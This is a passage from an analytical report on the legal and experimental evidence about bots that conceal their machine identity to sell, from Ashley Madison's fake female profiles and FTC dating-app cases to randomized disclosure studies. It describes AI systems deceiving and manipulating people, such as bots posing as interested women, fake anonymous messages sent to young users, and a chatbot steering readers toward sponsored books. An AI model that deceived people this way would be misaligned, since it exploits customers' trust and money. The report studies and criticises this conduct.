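This is very close to the Canadian result, but the agreement is less impressive than it looks because the calculation treats the 80% as the share of buyers who had received a bot message, and the breakdown of first purchases suggests that it was something else. The breakdown shows only that at least 59% of buyers had received one. If the true share was 59%, men who received bot messages were slightly less likely to buy than the others, and the estimated effect disappears. If it was 90%, the attributable share rises to 72%. Nobody has published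 the true share, but it is probably well above 59%, since many men who bought credits to write to a fake profile or a real woman must also have received bot messages.

The estimate also assumes that both numbers describe the same men over the same period. Newitz's count covers everyone in the 2015 database, across about 50 countries, while the company's analysis may have covered fewer countries or a shorter period.

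An even bigger assumption is that the men who received bot mail would otherwise have bought at the same rate as the men who did not. A man who logs in every evening gives the bots more opportunities to write to him than one who looks around for two minutes and never returns, and he is also more likely to buy credits whether or not a bot writes. This makes the bots look more effective than they were. There is also an error in the other direction, because men who received no bot mail could still find Angels in their searches and pay to write to them. The calculation treats those purchases as if the fake women had played no part.

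### The bots, the paywall and the men's hopes

The Canadian figures are the better evidence, and they suggest that the bots brought in about half of the revenue. Even so, most men did not pay. The FTC counted 15.8 million male profiles from the United States and just over 1.4 million paying customers between 2002 and 2015, or about one for every eleven male profiles. The bots could fail with most men and still be profitable because each extra message cost the company almost nothing.

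The purchases also depended on the paywall. Men paid before they could test the bots, so a first purchase is no evidence of conversational skill. On a free site, a man could have answered the greeting with a question and found out within a minute that something was wrong. Fabius Maximus noted that Ashley Madison made millions with bots far simpler than ELIZA and concluded that "bots can easily become good enough for men", but first purchases don't support that conclusion.

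Hope also drove much of the spending. Canadian men still spent about $60,000 a month while the engagers were off, presumably because of the advertisements, the welcome message, the profiles and the real women on the site. Salon's *Ashley Madison's fembot fantasy* (2015), whose subtitle refers to "our demand for ersatz companionship", placed part of the blame on the customers. Some of them may have been content with make-believe, but the revenue figures cannot show how many.

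Later claims for compensation also don't show what customers believed when they paid. The U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Missouri's *Notice of Class Action Settlement* (2017) offered customers up to $500 for credits they believed in good faith they had spent on engagers, so a claim depended on what a customer believed after the leak.

The Canadian comparison also cannot separate the effect of deception about identity from the effect of receiving a message, because no group of men received the same messages with a clear label. Kushner reports that the site's terms of service had for years described the Angels as an attempt to "simulate communications with real members", but a sentence in the terms of service is a poor substitute for a label on the message. Biderman seems to have worried about more visible disclosure. When a section on the Angels appeared in the site's Wikipedia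 entry, he emailed his staff that this was "really problematic", and the director of social media promised to change it back.

The sales figures also can't show which bots were better at conversation. To test that, the company would have had to assign men at random to programs that differed in skill, but in Canada it only turned the same engagers off and on. Even a randomized comparison might have found little difference in first purchases, because a modern language model and a list of stock greetings can both open with "hey there". The model's advantage would have come after the first purchase, when Ashley Madison's engagers had gone silent but a model could have kept the man talking and buying more credits.

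## Regulators' case files on fake profiles and AI sellers

Hackers made Ashley Madison's sales figures public, but a regulator can obtain similar records by legal order. The FTC quotes some of these records when it sues a company, so its complaints against dating sites and messaging apps contain numbers the companies would probably never have published. But FTC lawyers choose those numbers to prove a violation, and under US law a practice can be deceptive even if nobody has paid anything.

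### A test of what is likely to mislead

The FTC (1983) explained its legal test in the Policy Statement on Deception, a letter to Congress. First, a company must have said, omitted or done something likely to mislead. Second, the FTC judges this from the viewpoint of a consumer acting reasonably in the circumstances. Third, the point must be material, meaning likely to affect what the consumer chooses or does.

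Because the test is whether a practice is likely to mislead, the FTC does not have to show that anyone was misled. It could act against a dating site's fake greetings before any member had bought credits. Payments are useful mainly as evidence of materiality and harm. When materiality is in doubt, the FTC accepts proof that a product with the advertised feature costs more than a comparable one without it. It also accepts reliable surveys and credible testimony.

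The FTC holds that injury exists if consumers "would have chosen differently but for the deception". A disclosure experiment estimates the same counterfactual, but an experimenter has to measure how many people would have chosen differently, whereas the FTC only has to show that different choices were likely. Often it doesn't have to show even that, because it presumes that express claims are material. It also infers that an implied claim is material when there is evidence that the seller meant to convey it. Intent is not part of the test, but evidence of intent makes a case easier to prove. The Ashley Madison emails about making fake profiles more personal are evidence of this kind.

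The FTC considers a practice deceptive if it misleads "a significant minority" of reasonable consumers, so a program that fooled far fewer than half of its judges could still be deceptive under this standard. The FTC does not hold a company responsible for outlandish misunderstandings, such as the belief that all Danish pastry comes from Denmark, but a consumer can be hopeful and still be reasonable. Its policy statement quotes a ruling on diet products that called promises of weight loss without dieting a "Siren's call" to people who hate dieting. The seller lost that case, so Platt's joke about men who wanted to be deceived would have been a poor defense for Ashley Madison.

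The FTC also takes people's preferences as given, without asking whether they are sensible. If customers would rather write to a woman than to a program that writes equally well, a customer who enjoyed writing to the program can still have a case.

It is harder to prosecute a company for not disclosing that customers are dealing with a machine than for using a fake photograph. The policy statement describes a complaint against a company that sold unmarked craft goods in Alaska. FTC staff argued that buyers would assume Alaska Natives had made the goods by hand, but the Commission dismissed the complaint because the staff had no evidence that buyers assumed this. A customer-service program that isn't identified as a program resembles those unmarked goods. To win such a case, a regulator might need a belief check, such as a survey of whether customers think they are writing to a person.

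### Virtual Cupids and engagers

JDI Dating, an English company with 18 dating websites, was the first online dating service that the FTC took to court. According to the FTC (2014), people who set up a free profile immediately received messages that seemed to come from interested members nearby. Almost all came from computer-generated profiles that the company called Virtual Cupids. Members could not reply without a subscription, which cost $10 to $30 a month. The only sign that a profile was fake was a small "v" inside a "C" on the profile page, which the FTC thought users were unlikely to see or understand.

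JDI settled for $616,165 without admitting wrongdoing, according to ABA Journal's *'Virtual cupids' duped dating website members, FTC suit says; company settles*. The FTC announced one figure for both the fake messages and subscriptions that renewed automatically without proper notice, so the sum does not show what the Virtual Cupids earned. The FTC also gave no number for the "many users" who upgraded because of the fake messages.

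The order required JDI to tell potential members clearly if virtual profiles would write to them. If the company had kept the Virtual Cupids and added that notice, comparing its sales before and after would have given a rough estimate of the disclosure gap. But according to ABA Journal, it agreed to stop using fake profiles.

The FTC's December 2016 case against Ashley Madison was mostly about data security. Only one of the complaint's five counts concerned the 28,417 fake engager profiles, all but three of which were female.

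In the same complaint, the FTC gave more precise figures for another false promise. Ashley Madison sold a $19 service called Full Delete, which was supposed to remove a customer's information, but the company kept some of it for up to a year. Between December 2012 and December 2015, 125,714 US customers paid $2,388,566 for it. For the engagers, the FTC wrote only that consumers upgraded "in many instances". Full Delete payments are easy to connect to the deception because customers were buying what the company had falsely promised. Payments for credits are harder to connect to the engagers because a man could also use his credits to write to real women.

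Official announcements gave very different sums for the settlement. The New York attorney general's press release, reposted by the blogger Dissent (2016) in *$17.5 Million Settlement With Owner Of Ashleymadison.com*, put it at $17.5 million. The FTC (2016) announced a judgment of $8.75 million but agreed to suspend most of it once the company paid $828,500. The company owed another $828,500 to 13 states and the District of Columbia, which brought the total to about $1.66 million, or about 3.5% of the site's estimated US revenue for 2015. The full judgment would become due if the company had misrepresented its finances, which suggests that the FTC had reduced the payment to what the company could afford.

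### Match's subscriptions after fraudulent messages

Match.com members with free accounts could receive messages but not read them. When a message arrived, Match automatically sent the member a notice with lines such as "He just emailed you!" and "Could he be the one?" and an invitation to subscribe. The FTC sued in September 2019, alleging that millions of the contacts that triggered these notices came from accounts Match had already flagged as probably fraudulent.

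Match had not created these accounts, and many of the senders were human scammers. The FTC described romance scams, phishing, and extortion with compromising pictures. Match (2019) replied that the vast majority were not romance scammers but "spam, bots, and other users" with commercial purposes. Neither side published how many were machines. The case is therefore mainly about claim deception. The notice led members to believe someone was sincerely interested in them, which was false whether the sender was a scammer or a program.

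The FTC's *Complaint for Permanent Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Relief* (2019) contains two separate counts of subscriptions, both for the period from June 2016 to May 2018:

- Match's own analysis found that consumers bought 499,691 subscriptions within 24 hours of receiving an advertisement for a fraudulent message.
- About 2.25 million free members received some 4 million messages that Match would have held back for a fraud check if those members had been subscribers. More than 250,000 of them, or about 11%, subscribed within 24 hours.

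The first count includes a wider range of messages, and the FTC did not say how many people received them. Dividing 499,691 by 2.25 million would therefore produce a meaningless rate.

The 11% is an attribution figure, so it may include members who would have subscribed without a notice. Finding the incremental effect would require knowing what share of similar members subscribed on a day without one. If that share were 1%, about 22,500 of the 2.25 million would have subscribed anyway, and the notices would have caused most of the 250,000 subscriptions. If it were 8%, about 180,000 would have subscribed anyway, and the notices would have caused only about 70,000. The share could be that high, even for a single day, if scammers wrote mostly to new members, who were probably already deciding whether to pay. Some of Match's notices also offered 25% off, and the discount alone could have produced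 sales.

It would also help to know how many members subscribed after a genuine message. Match's notice withheld the text of the message, so members saw much the same notice whether or not the sender was honest, and the subscription rates after genuine and fraudulent messages should be similar. Similar rates would suggest that members could not tell the difference before paying, but would not mean that the fraudulent messages were harmless. People who subscribed after a genuine message could at least meet the sender, while those who answered a scammer either reached the scammer or, if Match had already deleted the account, found a profile marked "unavailable".

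Match probably had the data for this comparison. It later confirmed that 87.8% of the accounts whose messages it had withheld from subscribers were fraudulent. Some of the rest probably belonged to honest members whom the software had flagged by mistake. Match could have compared how many people subscribed after hearing from these members with how many subscribed after hearing from confirmed scammers. The same software had flagged both groups, so they would have been more alike than scammers and ordinary members.

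Match replied that fraud had accounted for 1% or less of its email since 2013. This doesn't necessarily contradict the FTC, because 4 million messages would be 1% of 400 million.

### The court dismissed the claims about fraudulent messages

These figures were never tested at trial. On March 24, 2022, Judge Ed Kinkeade dismissed both counts about fraudulent messages, according to the docket on PacerMonitor. In one count, the FTC accused Match of sending deceptive notices, and in the other, of exposing new subscribers to fraud. The judge dismissed them "with prejudice", so the FTC could not file them again.

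The judge relied on Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, which protects online services from liability for content that other people provide. Match had written the notices, but he held that the harmful material was the user's message and that the notices were neutral tools for passing it on. Advertising Law Updates' *Court Says Section 230 Immunity Bars Certain FTC False Advertising Claims* calls the decision a "big loss" for the FTC. Eric Goldman's *Quick Links from the Past Year, Part 7 (Section 230)* reprints a passage in which the judge noted that the FTC had not accused Match of creating fraudulent accounts.

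JDI Dating and Ashley Madison created their fake profiles themselves, so this defense would probably have failed for them. It would probably also fail for a company that used its own language model to write to customers. In all of these cases, a member who pays to read a fake admirer's message has the same false belief, but the company's liability depends on who created the fake admirer.

Kinkeade also dismissed the FTC's claims for money under the first four counts. The FTC had sought $844 million (Global Dating Insights, *Match Group Avoid $844 Million Fine For Defrauding Customers*). In August 2022 he dismissed the two message claims against a Match subsidiary as well (Mealey's, *Judge Again Dismisses 2 FTC Claims Against Match*, 2022). The two sides settled the rest of the case on June 9, 2025, which would have been the first day of trial (Brewer, *Match Group Settles FTC's Fake-Unsubscribe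 Suit*, 2025).

In August 2025, the FTC announced that Match had agreed to pay $14 million. The FTC tied the settlement to three other practices: a six-month guarantee with poorly disclosed conditions, the suspension of customers who disputed charges, and a difficult cancellation process. The FTC's *Proposed Order for Permanent Injunction, Monetary Judgment, and Other Relief* (2025) has no provision on fraudulent messages, and in it Match neither admits nor denies the allegations. The payment works out to about $28 for each of the 499,691 subscriptions, but this is not an estimate of what the messages cost anyone.

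### Machines that misled customers and a company that lied about its AI

The case against NGL Labs concerned an app on which people, many of them young, invited anonymous messages from friends. The app had fewer than a thousand downloads in its first six months, according to ZwillGen, a law firm. The FTC alleged that in 2022 the company began sending users computer-generated messages such as "are you straight?" and "I know what you did". It then advertised NGL Pro, a $9.99-a-week service that was supposed to reveal who had sent them.

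NGL's users allegedly had two false beliefs, that a friend had written to them and that paying would reveal which one. Labeling the fake messages as automated would have corrected the first belief and removed the reason to pay to identify their sender. But users who received real messages would still have been buying a service that, according to the complaint, did not identify the sender. NGL and its founders agreed to pay $4.5 million to settle with the FTC and the Los Angeles District Attorney's Office, and the FTC was still reviewing refund claims in 2026.

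The Cox Media Group case also involved false claims and AI, but no machine deceived anyone. The broadcaster and two marketing firms sold advertisers a service called Active Listening. They claimed that its algorithm picked up conversations from smart devices and used them to find likely customers, according to National Law Review's *FTC to Require Cox Media Group, Two Other Firms to Pay* (2026). The FTC (2026) alleged that the companies were lying about the service. Bloomberg Law's *FTC Fines Cox Media Group Over Deceptive Ad Targeting Claims* (2026) reports that the FTC considered the service illegal even if it had worked. The Desk (2026) reported that the settlement became final in August 2026, with Cox paying $880,000 and the other firms $25,000 each.

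A count of "AI deception cases" could easily include all five of these companies, although the false beliefs came about in different ways:

| Case | Who or what misled customers | What customers allegedly believed | Kind of deception |
|---|---|---|---|
| JDI Dating | The company's automated profiles | A member nearby was interested | Identity and claim |
| Ashley Madison | The company's automated profiles | A real woman was interested | Identity and claim |
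| Match | Scammers, spammers and bots, through Match's notices | Someone was sincerely interested | Mainly claim |
| NGL Labs | The company's automated messages | A friend had written, and payment would reveal who | Identity and claim |
| Cox Media | The companies' own marketing | An AI service could use overheard conversations | Claim |

AI companion apps are a newer target, and the main issue is often claim deception here too. In January 2025 three advocacy groups asked the FTC to investigate Luka, which sells the AI companion Replika. Tech Justice Law Project's *TJLP, Young People’s Alliance, and Encode File FTC Complaint* (2025) accuses the company of deceptive marketing and design aimed at vulnerable people. Replika's customers know that it is an AI, so labeling it as one would not show whether the promises about it are true.

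Tech Justice Law Project's *TJLP and Partners File FTC Complaint Concerning Mental Health Chat(ter)bots* (2025) describes a complaint that is closer to identity deception. It concerns chatbots from Character.AI and Meta that posed as licensed therapists. A user who believes a bot is licensed has been misled about its qualifications, and perhaps also about whether it is human. In August 2025 the Texas attorney general opened an investigation into whether the two companies had deceptively marketed chatbots as mental health tools.

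The advocacy groups' complaints are requests for action, not findings, and the groups could not demand internal records. The FTC can, and in September 2025 it sent several companies that offer AI companions a standard set of compulsory questions, its *Order to File a Special Report* (2025). The FTC (2025) resolution behind the orders covers how these companies use disclosures and advertising to inform users about what their products do. The FTC questioned the companies without first accusing them of anything, so their answers, if published, could give a more representative picture than its lawsuits do.

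### Laws that require a label

Some newer laws require companies to disclose that people are dealing with a machine, so regulators do not have to prove that concealing it misled anyone. California's bot disclosure law, in force since July 2019, is fairly narrow: it prohibits using a bot online to mislead a person in California about its artificial identity, but only if the purpose is to knowingly deceive that person about the content of the communication to encourage a purchase or influence a vote. A company that clearly discloses the bot is not liable under this law.

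This law therefore requires intent, unlike the FTC's test. It would probably cover a program that poses as an interested woman to sell credits, but probably not a company's chatbot "Emma" if it answered questions about refunds accurately, even if every customer thought it was human.

A second California law, in effect since January 1, 2026, covers companion chatbots whatever the operator's purpose. If a reasonable person would mistake the chatbot for a human, the operator must give clear notice that it is artificial. Anyone injured by a violation can sue for their losses or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater.

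Article 50 of the European Union's AI Act covers many more systems. Companies must design AI systems that interact directly with people to tell them they are dealing with an AI, unless this is obvious to a reasonably well-informed and attentive person. This duty took effect on August 2, 2026. A regulator does not have to prove that anyone bought something or lost money. Fines can reach €15 million or 3% of a company's worldwide annual revenue, whichever is higher.

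These laws could also produce new outcome data. If a shop labels its chatbot on a known date and changes nothing else about it, comparing sales before and after gives a rough estimate of the disclosure gap. Like Ashley Madison's Canadian figures, this comparison would have no control group. It would also measure only identity deception, since a labeled chatbot can still make false claims about what it sells.

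### How far the case files can be trusted

The best reason to read these cases is the documents that companies were compelled to hand over. Outsiders could not otherwise have learned that Match tracked how many people subscribed after fraudulent messages. The NGL complaint quotes an internal joke that users who shared the app every day received only "fake questions", and the FTC repeated the quote on its business blog. Judge tests and sales totals cannot provide such direct evidence of what a company knew.

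But these companies are not a random sample. The FTC sues when it has "reason to believe" that a company has broken the law and thinks a case would serve the public interest. Its policy statement also advises caution about bringing cases over cheap products that people buy often and can easily evaluate, since their sellers need repeat customers and have little reason to lie. Suppose 100 companies use unlabeled bots and the FTC sues the three whose customers complain most. Those three companies' bots are probably worse than average, or at least easier to catch. If people never found out that a bot had misled them, it would be unlikely to appear in a case file.

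The allegations in the files are also one side's account. Match accused the FTC of misrepresenting internal emails and relying on "cherry-picked data", and the case settled before a judge or jury decided who was right. Shortly before the planned trial, the FTC's exhibit list, proposed findings and trial brief were still under temporary seal, so the public could not check them.

Penalties are even less useful for measuring deception, because they depend on what a company can afford, which claims survive in court and what else is in the case. Cox Media paid the FTC slightly more than Ashley Madison did, although Ashley Madison's bots had contacted millions of men.

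Regulators could improve the evidence by asking for comparison figures along with the damaging ones. In a case like Match's, they could request subscription rates after fraudulent messages, after genuine messages and on days without any message. Companies that test different versions of a chatbot on their customers may also have randomized results, which a regulator that can compel disclosure could request.

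## Field experiments that reveal or conceal the machine

Neither Ashley Madison's leaked figures nor the FTC's case files include customers who received the same messages with a clear label. A disclosure experiment adds this comparison group. The best-known example is *Machines vs. Humans* (Luo, Tong and colleagues, 2019), in which a financial services company phoned more than 6,200 customers to offer loan renewals. Each customer was randomly assigned a call from a proficient worker, an inexperienced worker or a voice bot.

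The experiment also randomized when the bot's customers learned that it was a bot. According to *Artificial Intelligence Can Improve Sales by Four Times* (2019), from the journal's publisher, INFORMS, some customers never learned this, while others learned it at the beginning of the conversation, after it ended, or after they had bought.

Bots that never disclosed that they were bots sold as well as proficient workers and four times as well as inexperienced ones. When bots disclosed this at the beginning, the purchase rate fell by 79.7%. So for every 100 sales by the undisclosed bots, inexperienced workers made about 25 and the disclosed bots about 20.

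Customers were randomly assigned to groups, so we can infer that the undisclosed bot would have lost nearly 80% of its sales if it had identified itself at the start. The share of its buyers who would have declined could be higher, because disclosure may also have persuaded a few customers who would otherwise have said no.

*Machines vs. Humans* reports that the effect of disclosure held up after checks for unanswered calls and for customers who hung up before hearing the offer, although calls with an early disclosure were much shorter. Customers who knew they were talking to a bot were curt, and they thought it less knowledgeable and less empathetic. The effect was weaker when the disclosure came late and among customers who had used AI before.

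### What the disclosure gap measures

The 79.7% fall does not show how many customers took the bot for a person. That takes a little algebra. Let b be the share of people who believe an unlabeled machine is human, H the purchase rate of people who believe that, and M the purchase rate of people who know it is a machine. Assume for now that a label changes only this belief, and that everyone who sees or hears it takes it in. Then:

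- Purchase rate without the label: bH + (1 − b)M
- Purchase rate with the label: M
- Disclosure gap: bH + (1 − b)M − M = b(H − M)

The gap is therefore the share of people deceived multiplied by how much the deception matters to their purchases. Four imaginary shops show why sales figures cannot separate the two:

| Shop | Believe it is human (b) | Buy if they believe it (H) | Buy if they know (M) | Sales without label | Sales with label | Gap |
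|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90% | 10% | 2% | 9.2% | 2% | 7.2 points |
| B | 45% | 18% | 2% | 9.2% | 2% | 7.2 points |
| C | 90% | 10% | 10% | 10% | 10% | 0 |
| D | 0% | 18% | 10% | 10% | 10% | 0 |

Shops A and B have identical sales records, but A deceives twice as many customers as B. Shops C and D also have identical sales records, although C deceives nine in ten of its customers and D deceives none. The customers C deceives would have bought just as readily if they had known they were dealing with a machine.

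A positive gap sets a minimum for b. Since H − M cannot exceed 100 points, a gap of 7.2 points means that at least 7.2% of customers were deceived. For shop A, this minimum is far below the true figure of 90%.

Luo and colleagues' result is consistent with a similar range of effects. Believing the undisclosed bot was a person made a customer about five times as likely to buy if every customer believed it, or almost nine times as likely if only half did.

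A belief check solves the problem. If shop A asks a random sample of its unlabeled customers who they thought they were dealing with, and 90% say a person, then H − M is 7.2 ÷ 0.9 = 8 points. Comparing believers with skeptics without using the labeled group would be a mistake, because people who spot a machine may differ in other ways. They may, for example, be more experienced shoppers who buy less from anyone. Dividing the gap by b avoids this comparison. Skeptics learn nothing new from the label, so they buy at the same rate with or without it, and the whole gap comes from the believers. Strictly speaking, M is the rate at which those believers would buy if they knew they were dealing with a machine.

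*Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (Rauchfleisch and Jungherr, 2026) reports a real case that resembles shop D. In the study, 1,500 UK adults chatted with a bot that argued for a government policy. Support for the policy rose by 12.6 points on a 100-point scale without a label and by 13.1 points with a prominent "AI-generated" label. These results don't show that the label is useless, because it had almost no false belief to correct. In every group, including the unlabeled one, 98% to 99% of participants said they had talked to an AI chatbot.

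The same experiment shows that a belief check needs careful wording. Almost 30% of the unlabeled group wrongly remembered seeing a label, and participants were much better at reporting what they had talked to than at recalling how they knew.

*Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects* (2025) estimates H − M more directly. The researchers showed 1,601 Americans an AI-written message about a policy and randomly told them that an expert AI or a human policy expert had written it, or told them nothing about the author. The message was about equally persuasive in each case. Because the researchers assigned the belief about who wrote the message, they did not need to know b. But neither experiment asked anyone for money, and people may care more about who is selling them a loan than about who wrote an argument.

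### Drivers who dropped out of the call

A label can change how long people listen as well as what they believe about the speaker, but the formula assumes that it changes only their beliefs. Xu, Dai and Yan tested this in *Identity Disclosure and Anthropomorphism in Voice Chatbot Design* (2026) with YunYou Freight, a Chinese platform whose voice bot phones truck drivers to ask whether they can carry a load. They randomly assigned 11,000 drivers to six versions of the call. Some versions added interjections such as "well" and "super", fillers such as "that, uh", or both.

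Xu and colleagues' online appendix contains the full estimates for 10,703 of the drivers. With the plain, undisclosed bot, about 85% of drivers responded and about 35% were willing to take the load. The other versions changed these rates as follows:

| Version of the call | Change in response | Change in willingness to take the load |
|---|---|---|
| Plain, with disclosure | −11.1 points | +0.8 points |
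| Interjections | +5.6 points | +10.1 points |
| Fillers | +7.3 points | +19.7 points |
| Interjections and fillers | +7.3 points | +13.3 points |
| Interjections, fillers and disclosure | +1.8 points | +15.0 points |

Disclosure in the plain version cut responses from about 85% to 74%, but the share of willing drivers rose by 0.8 points. That rise could easily be due to chance, and the true effect could be anything from a fall of about 2 points to a rise of about 4. A study would therefore have found a clear disclosure gap if it counted only responses, but not if it counted only willing drivers.

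The simplest explanation is that most of the drivers who dropped out would have turned down the load anyway. The researchers' check for nonresponse fits this. Among drivers who responded, disclosure appears to increase willingness by 7.5 points, from 35 of 85 (about 41%) to 36 of 74 (about 49%). The percentage rose because fewer drivers responded, while the number willing stayed almost the same.

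Any check that leaves out people who hung up can mislead, because once the disclosure has driven some people away, those who remain are no longer comparable with the other group. If the least interested customers hang up, the remaining ones will look unusually keen, and the gap in purchases between the two groups will be too small. Luo and colleagues still found a large fall in purchases after checking for hang-ups, so hang-ups alone probably do not explain it. Comparing everyone the company called is safer, and it also counts all the lost sales.

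There are other reasons why the truckers reacted less than the loan customers. The drivers did not have to commit to anything, because the bot told them that somebody would discuss the price later. In the sample scripts, the bot also said that it was an AI customer service agent and then said "I am the dispatcher" of the company, so a driver could have concluded that a person had taken over from the machine. Without a belief check, nobody can tell how many drivers still thought they were talking to a human.

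### Cheap service, bad timing and curiosity

Even a customer who stays on the line after being told that the caller is a machine may infer that the company is cutting costs, that the bot will not understand his question, or that nobody will be responsible if something goes wrong. These inferences would lower purchases even if the customer did not object to machines as such.

Some evidence suggests that people's reactions to AI depend on the reason given for using it. *Unspectacular Feed* (2026) describes a study by Li and Lu in which people responded better to AI-generated news images when told they were used to protect privacy than when told they were used to save money. It also cites 13 experiments by Schilke and Reimann in which people trusted someone less after learning that the person had used AI. The AI users in those experiments were usually not using a false identity, so the loss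 of trust cannot all come from learning that a supposed human was a machine.

A company could test whether disclosing that a caller is an AI lowers sales because customers expect poor service. It would tell some customers only that the caller was an AI. It would tell others also that the AI had the same authority as a human agent, or that a person would take over on request. If the added sentence recovered most of the lost sales, the original loss would mainly reflect expectations of poor service. The company could also have some human callers open with an unflattering fact about themselves, such as being new to the job, to measure how much a discouraging first sentence reduces sales when no AI is involved.

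Luo and colleagues partly tested whether the timing of disclosure matters by telling some customers that the seller was a machine after the conversation but before they decided whether to buy. This hurt sales less than telling them at the start, although the two should have hurt sales equally if customers cared only about whether the seller was human. One explanation is that early disclosure spoils the conversation, so customers never hear the offer properly. Another is that by the end of the call customers had more or less decided and found it awkward to change their minds. In that case, the smaller drop in sales understates how much the deception mattered.

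Disclosing that AI wrote an advertisement can also attract people. In *Do Consumers Respond Positively to ChatGPT-Aided Ads?*, He, Huang and Meng ran shampoo advertisements on the Chinese social network Weibo in June and July 2023. Posts reached about 48,000 viewers on average. Those labeled as written by ChatGPT received 48.1% more responses than the same text without a label, and those labeled as written by a human and ChatGPT together received 30.6% more.

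He and colleagues attribute this negative gap to the label catching people's attention, which is a better explanation than the preference for machine-written advertising that the formula would imply. The increase came mainly from clicks to see the full post, rather than from likes. ChatGPT was only about half a year old, so a shampoo advertisement credited to it was a novelty. The measured responses also included likes, comments, and clicks on profile photos and the purchase link, but not sales.

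Their separate survey of 1,055 people supports the idea that labels have effects of their own. Naming ChatGPT as the writer raised an advertisement's score by about 3%, and naming a human raised it by about 4%. Since both labels helped, some of the benefit probably came from naming any author at all. The label also can't correct a false belief in readers who have never wondered who wrote the advertisement.

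The Weibo sample was also limited because the platform banned labels on posts written by ChatGPT several days into the experiment. This left only 46 posts with the ChatGPT label and 36 with the joint one. The researchers compared them with unlabeled posts that used the same text, which removes differences in writing quality.

### Humanlike manners without a hidden identity

In the last version of Xu and colleagues' call, the bot used humanlike speech and disclosed that it was a bot. Drivers were 15 points more willing to take the load than with the plain, undisclosed bot, which shows that a bot can benefit from sounding human without concealing what it is. When the humanlike bot used both interjections and fillers, disclosure lowered responses by 5.5 points and made no clear difference to willingness.

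Schanke, Burtch and Ray (2020), in *Estimating the Impact of 'Humanizing' Customer Service Chatbots*, studied humanlike behavior in text. A US clothing retailer bought used clothes from its customers, and the researchers replaced the staff who handled these purchases on Facebook Messenger with a chatbot. The bot asked about the clothes and made a cash offer, and a customer who accepted could print a shipping label. The researchers randomized whether the bot joked, delayed its replies as if typing, or showed "social presence", such as a human name and a friendlier style.

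Customers completed more transactions when the bot had more of these features. The experiment varied the bot's behavior but did not randomize whether customers were told it was a bot, so the increase is not a disclosure gap. Psychologists have long found that people apply social rules, such as politeness, to computers that take turns in a conversation. Customers could have enjoyed the jokes while knowing that software was telling them. A humanlike manner can therefore raise M, the purchase rate of people who know it is a bot, without changing b.

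Schanke and colleagues also randomly varied the size of the cash offer. Customers who met the bot with all three humanlike features reacted more strongly to the amount. The researchers suspect that a humanlike bot makes people wonder whether the offer is fair, because a person might be trying to take advantage of them.

If believing that the bot is human has the same effect, the disclosure gap will depend on the price. For example, 90% of customers might take the bot for a person. If a generous offer is accepted by 50% of them and 40% of customers who know it is a bot, the gap is +9 points. If the rates for a stingy offer are 15% and 20%, the gap is −4.5 points. The bot deceives the same share of customers in both cases, but a retailer that tested only one price could conclude that the deception helped or hurt sales, depending on the price it tested.

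### Debt collectors with an obviously artificial voice

Human and machine callers can also differ in ability, and a comparison between them will then mix the effect of ability with the effect of identity. *Better than Human?* (Choi, Huang and colleagues, 2024) studied a Chinese consumer lender that used both to collect late payments. The AI's synthetic voice was easy to recognize, so borrowers had no reason to mistake the AI for a person.

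Each month, the lender randomly set aside 10% of its larger cases in which a borrower was late for the second time. In half of them, the AI made the calls from the second to the fifth day after the due date, and then human callers took over. In the other half, humans made all the calls. By day five, the AI had collected 12% less of the overdue debt than the human callers, measured as a share of the total owed. The difference shrank to 2% by day ten and was still 0.7% a year later. Borrowers whom the AI had called first were also 2.3 percentage points more likely to be late with their next monthly payment, compared with a base rate of 60%.

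Choi and colleagues call this lasting damage, and they checked whether other weak starts also caused it. Borrowers who first heard from an inexperienced worker, or on a weekend, also paid less at first but caught up within days. Even these weaker human calls, they point out, worked much better than the AI's. The lasting damage may therefore not be unique to AI, since an equally ineffective human might have done the same.

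Some of the shortfall came from differences in ability and effort. Human callers made almost one more call per borrower on the first day, and their conversations were longer. When the AI could not classify what a borrower had said, it repeated the consequences of not paying and ended the call. Early hang-ups do not seem to explain the difference, since borrowers were about as likely to hang up on a human within ten seconds as on the AI.

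Promises may explain more of the difference in repayment. Borrowers were 21% less likely to promise the AI that they would pay than to promise a human. Those who promised the AI were also 19 percentage points less likely to have paid by the end of the day than those who promised a human. Borrowers chose whether to promise, so these two groups may differ in other ways, but the result fits earlier research suggesting that people feel less obliged to a machine.

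This experiment lacks a group in which borrowers took a machine for a person. Luo and colleagues had all three kinds of caller, which allows a cleaner separation:

- Human caller compared with undisclosed bot: mainly the difference in selling ability, if most customers take the bot for a person.
- Undisclosed bot compared with disclosed bot: the disclosure gap.
- Human caller compared with disclosed bot: the two together.

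In Luo and colleagues' loan experiment, the first difference was about zero for proficient workers, and nearly all of the shortfall came from the disclosure. Only the last comparison is available for the debt collectors. The tasks also differed, because the loan customers accepted or declined an attractive offer within about a minute, while the debt collectors' borrowers had to repay money they owed.

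### Sellers built on language models

Most of these bots predate current language models, and customers have since become used to asking an AI for advice. *Selling in the Wild* (Tannenbaum, 2026) reports a much larger trial of a sales agent called Javo, which introduced itself as "an AI shopping assistant". Between May and September 2026, the trial randomly assigned 14.8 million visitors to 100 websites to Javo, another AI agent, no agent or, on 20 of the sites, human chat staff. Javo raised revenue per visitor by 10% compared with no agent. Of the visitors who chatted with Javo, 11.26% made a purchase, compared with 11.20% of those who chatted with human staff.

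If M was as low relative to H as in the 2019 loan calls, an openly labeled machine should have done far worse than people. Either customers now mind machines less, or they never minded them much when shopping on a website and starting the chat themselves.

The results call for caution, partly because Tannenbaum works for the company that sells Javo. The comparison with human staff covers only visitors who chose to chat. Some who ignored the AI assistant might have written to a person, so those who chatted with Javo may have been unusually comfortable with machines. Most importantly, every Javo customer saw the disclosure, so the trial cannot show whether Javo would have sold more without it.

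When a seller is labeled as AI, the more important deception may be about whose interests it serves. In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026) asked 2,012 frequent e-book readers to choose a book using either a search page or a chatbot. The researchers had randomly picked a fifth of the books to be "sponsored". When the search page put these books near the top, 22.4% of participants chose one, compared with 61.2% when the chatbot was instructed to promote them.

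Another group was warned that the chatbot would promote some products and saw "Sponsored" labels next to them. Of this group, 55.5% still chose a sponsored book. The 5.7-point drop was not statistically significant, and the published standard errors are consistent with anything from a slight increase to a drop of about 12 points.

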